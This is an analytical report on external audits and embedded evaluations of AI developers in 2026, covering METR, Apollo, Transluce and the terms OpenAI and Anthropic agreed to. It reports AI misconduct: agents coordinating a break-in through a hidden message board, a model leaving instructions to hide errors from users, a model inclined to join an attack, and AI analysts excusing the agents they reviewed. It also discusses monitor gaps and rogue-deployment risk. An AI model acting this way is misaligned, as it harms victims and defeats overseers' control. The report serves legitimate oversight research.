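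METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a more complicated account of the survey. METR had the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress, and an internal review of the report. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic counted one of them as a no even though that person never directly answered the question.

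METR also objected to the survey's design. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the published result would have looked the same if the other 15 had all privately put the chance at 40%. Employees could tell from the survey's title and wording that Anthropic was using it to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their answers, but it had read only summaries of those conversations.

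A larger problem was that Anthropic tried to rule out only full automation. METR pointed out that AI agents could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, and that this might speed up AI progress enough to create the same dangers.

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026). METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the fact that no public report since the model's release had shown Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. METR says it would likely have disagreed with the claim if it had relied only on the original report. The review can therefore support confidence in Opus 4.6, but an auditor working before release with only the company's evidence would probably have had to withhold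 approval.

METR again wrote two reviews. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated one takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it drops the objections to the miscounted employee and to the missing word "modest" in Anthropic's description of the tool improvements. It keeps the complaints about the survey's design and the gap in the argument. The audit therefore improved the report's accuracy more than the strength of its evidence.

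Anthropic had the right to redact the review and, because the process was still a pilot, to veto its publication. It used neither power, and METR could disclose at any time that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR has also tried a broader kind of audit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their AI was improving. METR assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not any company was about to release a model.

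METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the ability, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected the risk to grow within months.

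The companies had less control over this report than Anthropic had over the reviews. They could not block its publication, and saw a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy. But METR first wrote a private report for each company, which could then have any non-public information about itself removed or anonymised in the public version. METR promised to point out a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The published report includes a general statement that, apart from exceptions it notes, the redactions hid nothing important to those conclusions, and readers have to trust METR's judgement on this.

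Any company could also withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, although it does not accept payment for this work. It says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

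### Comparing companies and coming back

One argument for using auditors is that the same people can apply the same criteria to several companies. They may notice that two companies share a weakness neither has recognised, and customers can rely on their results instead of running their own checks. METR's report on four companies comes close to this, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Until auditors can publish comparisons, much of the benefit will be limited to the auditors and the companies.

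External auditors who haven't spent months with a team also have less reason to share its assumptions. METR's objections to the staff survey are a good example. If auditors document their methods properly, someone else can check the work or repeat it a year later. METR tentatively plans another round of its risk report for late 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits every year. The auditor checks a developer's practices against the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are documents that set out how developers will manage serious risks. Passing the audit therefore does not by itself establish that a model is safe. Where developers write their own frameworks, two companies can both pass even if one has promised much less than the other.

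A yearly auditor also learns little about what happens between visits. Brundage and colleagues consider annual or six-monthly reviews suitable for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and incident procedures. They also want reviews after major releases or incidents, automated checks on whatever changes daily, and conclusions that lapse when the facts behind them change. At OpenAI, less than seven weeks passed between the first sightings of the agents' message board in late May and the break-in on 11 July. An annual audit on a random date would have had only about a one in eight chance of falling in that period. But the security tests were unmonitored even before the agents found the message board, and an auditor who asked for a list of unmonitored agent work could have discovered that earlier.

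## What can evaluators working on site establish that auditors cannot?

An auditor who asks for a list of unmonitored agent work gets one written by the company. An embedded evaluator can try to compile one independently by examining the software that launches agents, talking to the engineers who run it, and starting a few harmless test agents to see which ones the monitors detect. In their September 2026 paper on the method, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. If evaluators ask for more, the company should provide it or explain specifically why it won't.

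Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could do all of this from elsewhere with the permissions of a remote employee. They favour working on site because the company can protect sensitive systems better there and follow-up questions take less effort. An auditor can also interview staff and ask for more evidence, so on-site evaluation differs from a deep audit in degree, and the difference depends heavily on how much access the evaluators get.

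### Systems, staff and documents

Embedded evaluators collect evidence from the company's systems, staff and documents. With access to the systems, they can test safeguards in operation instead of reading about the company's own tests. They can also find faults where two systems meet, even if each works properly by itself. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic in March 2026 would have been far from obvious to anyone without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An auditor working mainly from documents would probably not have known to look for them.

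Testing a live monitor can set off false alarms or interrupt real work. A company can label the evaluators' activity so its staff can filter out the resulting alerts. But staff who see the label know the alert is a test, so the exercise no longer shows how they would handle a real one.

Employees often know things nobody has written down, such as which safeguards their colleagues distrust. Evaluators can interview them, ask for demonstrations, sit in on meetings and read internal messages. Documents such as incident logs show how the safeguards have performed, and may suggest what to test next. If the company's report on its monitor describes only weak attacks, for example, an evaluator can try stronger ones.

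Suppose a company's written policy requires a monitor on every agent that can use the internet. An evaluator asks the engineers how they start such agents, then starts a harmless test agent in each of those ways. If the engineers believe coverage is complete but one test agent never appears in the monitor's log, the company has a fault it didn't know about. If all the test agents appear but an engineer mentions that teams sometimes get exemptions before a deadline, the evaluator can search the settings for exemptions. An auditor could do the same in principle, but would usually have to agree each step with the company first.

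An evaluator who asks only about work that the company monitors well can be misled, even when the evidence from systems, staff and documents is consistent.

Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. But an employee may also mention a worry in casual conversation that they have never raised with management. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from some excluded categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). That permission should help, but an engineer whose manager can see who has met the evaluators may still hold back. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has proposed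 that developers allow private interviews with staff. Private interviews would reduce this problem, but they would give the company less control over what its staff disclose.

Evaluators can rely less on people's candour if they ask about events that a log can confirm. They also need to speak to the right people. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July alert, for example, did not know about the message board that on-call staff had seen.

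### Beyond monitoring

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine the restrictions on agents and the models' alignment, as well as the monitors. Anthropic has reported that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the other agents are tidying up documents or have access to the company's most sensitive systems. An evaluator on site could look at the agents' permissions and try to find out whether an agent can obtain passwords or computing power that its task does not require. Charnock and colleagues knew of nobody who had carried out this kind of assessment.

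Evaluators could study alignment by testing versions of a model saved during training. During one stretch of training, OpenAI's o3 model went from voicing suspicion that it was being tested in 2% of cases to doing so in over 20%. A model might later stop voicing such thoughts while still acting on them, and someone who tested only the finished version would not see the change. A company's own tests can miss problems too. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

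Auditors could test saved versions remotely, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies could provide them cheaply. On-site work has a clearer advantage when evaluators want to know what caused a change, because this requires inspecting training tasks and scoring methods that companies guard closely.

### The three pilots of 2026

METR's March 2026 trial at Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of an AI developer. METR then worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, on two overlapping exercises at OpenAI. One tested the company's monitoring, and the other investigated the Hugging Face incident. CNA, a Singapore news outlet, describes the terms of the monitoring test. METR (2026) and Wijk and colleagues describe the Anthropic trial and the Hugging Face investigation.

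| | Anthropic's monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in 2026 | Three weeks in March | 21 July to 11 August | Six days over three visits, 29 July to 16 August |
| People | One from METR | One from METR, one from Redwood | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
| Access | Part of the internal monitoring and security systems | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and nine OpenAI researchers |
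| Main limits | Narrow scope; no reported test of how staff reviewed alerts | Escorts and company devices; no check of OpenAI's repairs | No use of the research model; no direct search of OpenAI's systems |
| Published | A short account, with more detail two months later | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose | A detailed report, with a statement about redactions |

Both monitoring tests found gaps the company had not known about. This is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find faults quickly, but it does not show that they had to be on site, because nobody gave a remote team the same access for comparison.

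The pilots were also small. They totalled about 65 person-days on site, or a little over a quarter of one person's working year, assuming everyone worked every weekday of the two monitoring tests and all six days of the investigation.

OpenAI's own figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored covered only coding agents. The evaluators who ran the test at OpenAI looked at all internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated only about 75% to 94% of this traffic was eligible for monitoring, which leaves about 6% to 25% ineligible.

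The new estimate doesn't show that OpenAI's narrower claim was false. The evaluators' range is also wide, and it counts traffic the monitors could have read, which may be more than they actually read.

The Hugging Face investigation shows the value of repeat visits. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues asked how OpenAI had compiled the data and noted in their second report that it was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. An OpenAI researcher also helped them check that nearly 19 million other entries in the same store did not look like deliberate messages. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI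 recovered.

But the investigators depended on OpenAI for all this and could not pursue some questions. A researcher at the company told them that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but testing that idea was outside the agreed scope. The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR's own list of what a thorough investigation needs includes running the models and searching the training data for similar incidents. By that standard, the investigators could describe the agents' behaviour in detail but had limited means of explaining it.

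### Relying on AI to read the evidence

The investigators could not have read the transcripts themselves. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 working years. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents instead, spending roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on analysing the message board.

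OpenAI also controlled how fast the agents could read. It raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Without the increase, they would have had to read less. A host that wanted to slow an investigation could leave the limit unchanged.

The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One analyst did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. A second then suggested that the first analyst had been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

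The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysts lied, but are not confident they would have noticed if the analysts had. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say an investigation like this would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

Better instructions helped somewhat. Evaluators could also test the AI analysts with planted cases, as they might test a monitor, though this would measure mistakes better than deliberate deception. Using a different model would make collusion less likely, but sending the transcripts to a rival company's model would expose OpenAI's secrets. Evaluators could instead run a freely available model on the host's computers, though it might be less capable. Whichever model they use, they need enough time to check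 a random sample of its conclusions by hand, which limits how much an on-site team can cover.

### Protecting trade secrets

CNA reports that companies worry evaluators could take secrets to competitors. The risk is greater than in an ordinary audit, because someone who works in the building may overhear conversations or notice projects unrelated to the assessment. Much of the information that companies most want to protect is also relevant to how dangerous a model is, so they cannot simply withhold it from evaluators.

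At OpenAI, the evaluators had escorts and used company devices that never left the premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could also limit each evaluator's account to what the work requires, log everything done on it, seat the evaluators away from unrelated projects, and check their notes before they take them out. Lawyers in American patent cases already work under similar restrictions when they inspect the other side's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away.

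Working on site can be safer than working remotely. Remote evaluators need passwords or keys that work over the internet, and a thief who obtains them may get the same access. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds confidential material from several AI companies is an attractive target, which is a good reason to keep that material on the companies' own machines.

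These safeguards can hamper the assessment. Escorts slow the work down, and they may hear what the evaluators ask and how staff reply. Checking the evaluators' notes gives the company a chance to influence their evidence. Restricting circulation leaves fewer people to catch mistakes. After the Anthropic pilot, METR gave the company a 26-page report, but only some of METR's own staff received even a redacted copy.

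Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for a fixed period afterwards. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under such a restriction might be less of a risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival. But the restriction would make recruitment harder in a field with few qualified people. It also wouldn't address the risk from an evaluation organisation that works inside two rivals at once, as METR may increasingly do. METR could assign a separate team to each company, but it would need more people and would find it harder to notice weaknesses the companies share.

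Some companies put certain subjects off limits. According to CNA, Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of its models). Excluding architecture is commercially understandable but could matter for safety. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure whether a new design gives a model more control over its written reasoning, since monitors rely on that reasoning. METR can still test how a model behaves, but it may not know when a design change calls for a new test.

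### How long to stay, and when to come

A visit of fixed length is the easiest to plan, but evaluators have to choose the length before they understand the systems, and the deadline discourages them from following up a surprise in the last week. A flexible visit continues until the evaluators have finished an agreed set of tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. This suits complicated systems better, though the company and the evaluators may disagree about when to stop. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest setting a maximum length.

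The companies keep changing their systems during and after an evaluation. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the summer test, and the evaluators' findings cover only the monitoring in place on or before 21 July. OpenAI later said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. A team that stayed on site could have repeated the tests.

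If evaluators can't stay permanently, they have to decide when to visit:

- At the company's invitation. This is easy to arrange and useful for trying out new methods, but the company may issue invitations mainly when it expects a good result.
- On a fixed schedule, such as every three months. The company cannot put off an awkward visit, but it has time to prepare for one.
- After an agreed event, such as a serious incident or a large increase in a model's abilities. This directs scarce evaluators to where they are needed, provided the company notices the event and reports it.
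- Without warning. The evaluators are more likely to see ordinary working conditions, but the company may struggle to arrange escorts, devices and access at short notice.

An evaluator visit triggered by events might not have happened before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff did not think the warning signs were serious enough to stop the tests, so they might not have called an evaluator either.

One advantage of continuous presence is that evaluators are there when temporary faults occur. Suppose a monitor stops working for three weeks before someone fixes it. An evaluator who makes one brief visit a year, on a random date, has about a 6% chance (3/52) of being there during the fault. If the visit lasts three weeks, the chance of any overlap is about 12% (6/52). Brief visits every three months raise the chance to 23%, and monthly visits to 69%. Brief visits are certain to coincide with the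 fault only if they are no more than three weeks apart.

These figures apply to faults that leave no usable record. An auditor who visits once a year may learn from old incident logs about a problem that ended months ago, but a faulty monitor may have left no alerts.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that continuous assessments are probably already justified because AI is advancing so quickly. Evaluators would see changes as they happened, and would already have contracts, accounts and some knowledge of the systems when an incident occurred. In July 2026, nine days passed between OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in and the investigators' first evening on site. Until companies and evaluators can manage a permanent arrangement, Charnock and colleagues recommend flexible visits on a regular schedule, with extra visits after major events. Their argument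 about timing is convincing, but none of the three pilots lasted more than about three weeks, so they could not show whether a permanent team would keep finding new problems or settle into routine.

### Can six people cover a whole company?

An evaluator who is always on site will be there when a fault occurs, but can easily miss it while looking at something else. Suppose six evaluators each read 20 short transcripts a day for 230 days a year, or 27,600 in total. If the company's agents complete ten million runs that year, and a three-week fault lets 50 harmful ones through, evaluators who choose transcripts at random have only about a 13% chance of reading even one of the 50. That is not much better than a yearly visitor's 6% chance of being there during the fault, although the visitor would still have to recognise it.

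The evaluators would do better to test the monitors. If they divide the company's systems into 12 areas and test one a week in turn, a fault that lasts three weeks has a 25% chance of being present when its area is tested. Twice as many evaluators could test two areas a week and double that chance. Automated tests run every day would catch nearly every fault of the kinds they cover, but the evaluators would still have to look for other kinds themselves.

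After Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and test results. In his experience of auditing large computer systems, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach and learn little about the rest. He also thinks Anthropic's comparison with banking weakens the company's case, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

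As Krell says, six people can't vouch for everything a company does. But they can be useful without reading everything. In one pilot, a single person found previously unknown gaps at Anthropic in three weeks. If METR's six researchers work there full-time, they will match the on-site time of all three pilots in about 11 working days. This should be enough to test the most important safeguards repeatedly. The evaluators still could not justify telling the public that the company has no serious problems elsewhere, and their reports would need to list the areas they did not reach.

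Krell wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. Qualified people may be harder to find than money, at least for METR, which says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It plans to spend some of this on evaluating monitors and investigating incidents. Placing six evaluators at each of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* would take 24 people, not counting replacements for those who rotate out or anyone checking the work from outside.

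Several organisations could share the work, each covering the subjects it knows best. Standard contracts and a company employee who coordinates requests would also save time, though evaluators should still be able to talk to other employees. In the meantime, Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from research and pre-release model testing.

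## What access have AI companies agreed to give?

On-site evaluators help only if the company lets them see what they need and publish what they find. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it remote access to two versions of the model and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. By November, OpenAI had agreed to much broader terms. OpenAI and Anthropic would both let evaluators work in their offices and publish unfavourable findings, though the two companies set very different conditions.

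### The promises of September 2026

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company on 12 September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

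The phrase is unclear about which employee's access an evaluator should have. An accountant at an AI company, for example, has no reason to see its training code. In October, METR suggested that evaluators should ideally have the code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Charnock and colleagues also include staff and documents in this access, and want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months.

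Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the relevant clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In a post quoted in ITPro, OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description mentions evaluators working on site or seeing what employees see. Going by these descriptions, a company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor once a year, which is much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

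Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made the same general promise by signing. Signing does not give evaluators office space or system access, or show whether a company has agreed terms with anyone. Google and Meta have some experience of outside scrutiny because they took part in METR's risk report early in 2026, but that pilot did not commit them to hosting evaluators later.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

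Under the agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October, METR's six evaluators have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The publication terms are a bigger change from earlier practice. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report in May, but according to Reuters it now has no veto over what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require redactions within narrow limits, and METR may dispute them in public if it does not reveal the withheld information.

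The negotiations seem to have been difficult. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly called on developers to allow timely publication and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

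Press accounts differ on how the exclusions work. Reuters describes the excluded subjects, such as model architecture, as off limits to METR. UA.News lists the same subjects as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because evaluators can take into account what they have seen, even if they cannot publish it. Both accounts could be right if the redactions cover excluded material that METR comes across by accident.

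### Anthropic's three levels

METR is so far the only evaluator at the top of a three-level system that Anthropic is developing:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly.
- At the third, they have employee-like access and much the same publication rights as at the second.

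SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR has reviewed two other parts of the report, publishing its views on misalignment on 20 October and on automated research on 5 November. Under the October terms, Anthropic could block SecureBio's criticism but not METR's.

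Some caution is reasonable because a published detail could help someone make a biological weapon. But Anthropic could redact such details, so it doesn't need a right to approve the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. It is also working with the consultancy Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

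OpenAI divided the work among several organisations. On 16 November, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs.

**Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full-time, that comes to about 520 person-days, or eight times the total for the three earlier pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI. They will look for subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces the four claims they are to assess:

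- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

There is some reason to doubt the first claim. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

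Apollo will receive relevant code and data, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. It can also query saved versions of the models. But it can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable. Outsiders will find this hard to check, since a company could describe almost anything about a training run as intellectual property.

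OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo may publish information from its conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

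Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one team starts its agents with the monitor switched off. If Apollo has access to that team's code, it can look for the setting and publish what it finds. If the team is outside the agreed scope, Apollo can only ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refuses, readers would learn of the refusal but perhaps very little about the problem.

The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes from being published, and an engineer can easily be wrong about another team's settings. But Apollo must tell OpenAI what it has heard when it requests an attestation. If only two or three approved employees could have known it, the request may reveal who told Apollo.

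**METR** will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and will have samples of saved models and records from training, tests and monitors. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, intended to be broader than the one in the summer, but had not settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

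**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and tests, along with selected alignment tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce for the work.

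Transluce may ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of non-public information.

A bigger restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another such model, it could not publish the finding, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

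**Goodfire**, which develops tools for studying how AI models work internally, will monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct undesirable behaviour. It will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of them. This may well make models safer, but it resembles technical help for OpenAI more than oversight on behalf of anyone outside the company.

### The terms compared

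| Arrangement | Systems and records | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Close to what Anthropic's risk assessors have; some subjects excluded | Staff encouraged to share information as with a colleague | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow review of one risk-report chapter | More limited than METR's | Anthropic must approve |
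| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Code, data, saved models and monitoring records for agreed claims | Employees selected by OpenAI | Two reports; redactions; attestation or independent proof for what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved models and records from one large training run | Depends on the agreed access | Permitted after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
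| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work progresses |

METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so readers who see its name on a report still need to know the terms of its access to judge how much the evaluators could examine. Transluce plans to describe its own terms using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for the conditions under which evaluators work. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare reports much more easily.

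### Conclusions without the evidence

Redactions can remove much of an argument even when the company cannot change the conclusion. In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent the pace from rising further.

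But METR said that the public version lacked some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore learn that METR found no serious bottleneck, but they cannot judge how hard it looked or which bottlenecks it considered. METR had been more reassuring about the redactions in its earlier risk report on four companies.

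The investigation had apparently been under way for months, so it may not show how Anthropic will use its powers under the October agreement. Anthropic may also have had good reasons for the redactions, since an account of what limits its research would interest competitors. METR's conclusion is still more credible than Anthropic's word alone would be, because METR saw the evidence. Because the report discloses that important findings are missing, readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

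Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove evidence simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's protocols also include periods of "responsible disclosure", presumably to allow time to fix a flaw before others can exploit it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees, describing its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

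Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in a report by the American broadcaster NPR that only two of the four organisations really seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers these conversations important because they show evaluators what they have missed. None of the four has access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another.

Former employees make a similar complaint. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, says employee-level access is different from being hired for a specific job. He thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning a promise that Altman should not have made so freely. Mikita Balesni, another dismissed safety researcher, recalls watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access when Altman had already committed the company to far greater,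 ongoing access.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what evaluators investigate and gives each evaluator different terms. The first objection is stronger, because different questions can reasonably require different access and Anthropic also treats its evaluators differently from one another.

More seriously, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will examine whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and METR may test the monitors again. To judge whether OpenAI would handle the next alert better, an evaluator would also have to examine how staff and managers make decisions, such as the June decision to let the security tests continue.

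The critics are right about the wording of Altman's pledge, but OpenAI has probably met the much looser commitment in the accord. Its announcement mentions that commitment but, according to thezvi, not the pledge.

The assessments still have some value. Nathan Calvin criticises METR's assignment as extremely narrow but considers the four projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Apollo calls its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

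### Why agree the scope in advance?

OpenAI says each engagement begins with an agreed scope and the access, resources and safety arrangements needed for a rigorous assessment. It developed its procedures with advice from the evaluators, and says they balance deep access with security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says evaluators are getting access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for judging important safety claims.

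The company also argues that nobody has yet established standards for embedded evaluation, and expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get statements from the company about what they have learned informally.

An agreed scope lets Apollo plan its tests around four claims, and lets readers check afterwards whether it addressed them. OpenAI can assemble the relevant data before the team arrives and limit how many of its secrets any one visitor learns. A small team allowed to look at everything might spend months deciding where to start.

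The disadvantage is that a scope written in advance reflects what the two sides already suspect. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July alert, for example, could hardly have asked an evaluator to examine a message board they did not know about. The agreed scope also limited the Hugging Face investigators, and METR may face the same problem now if it finds something in the large training run that it can explain only by looking at another part of the company.

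OpenAI could keep most of the advantages by fixing the initial questions and letting evaluators follow unexpected findings elsewhere. Transluce's right to request more access partly allows this, although OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, so outsiders will be able to see how flexible the scope was in practice.

OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models, give Transluce deeper access to the alignment tests, and include information about how test results affect OpenAI's model release decisions. They have not settled the details.

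## How can a supplier oversee its agents inside a customer's organisation?

An AI company that sells agents to a bank or a government department is an outsider there, as METR, Apollo and other evaluators are at AI companies, which decide how much the evaluators may see. What the supplier can see, and whether it can stop an agent, depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

### Where the model runs

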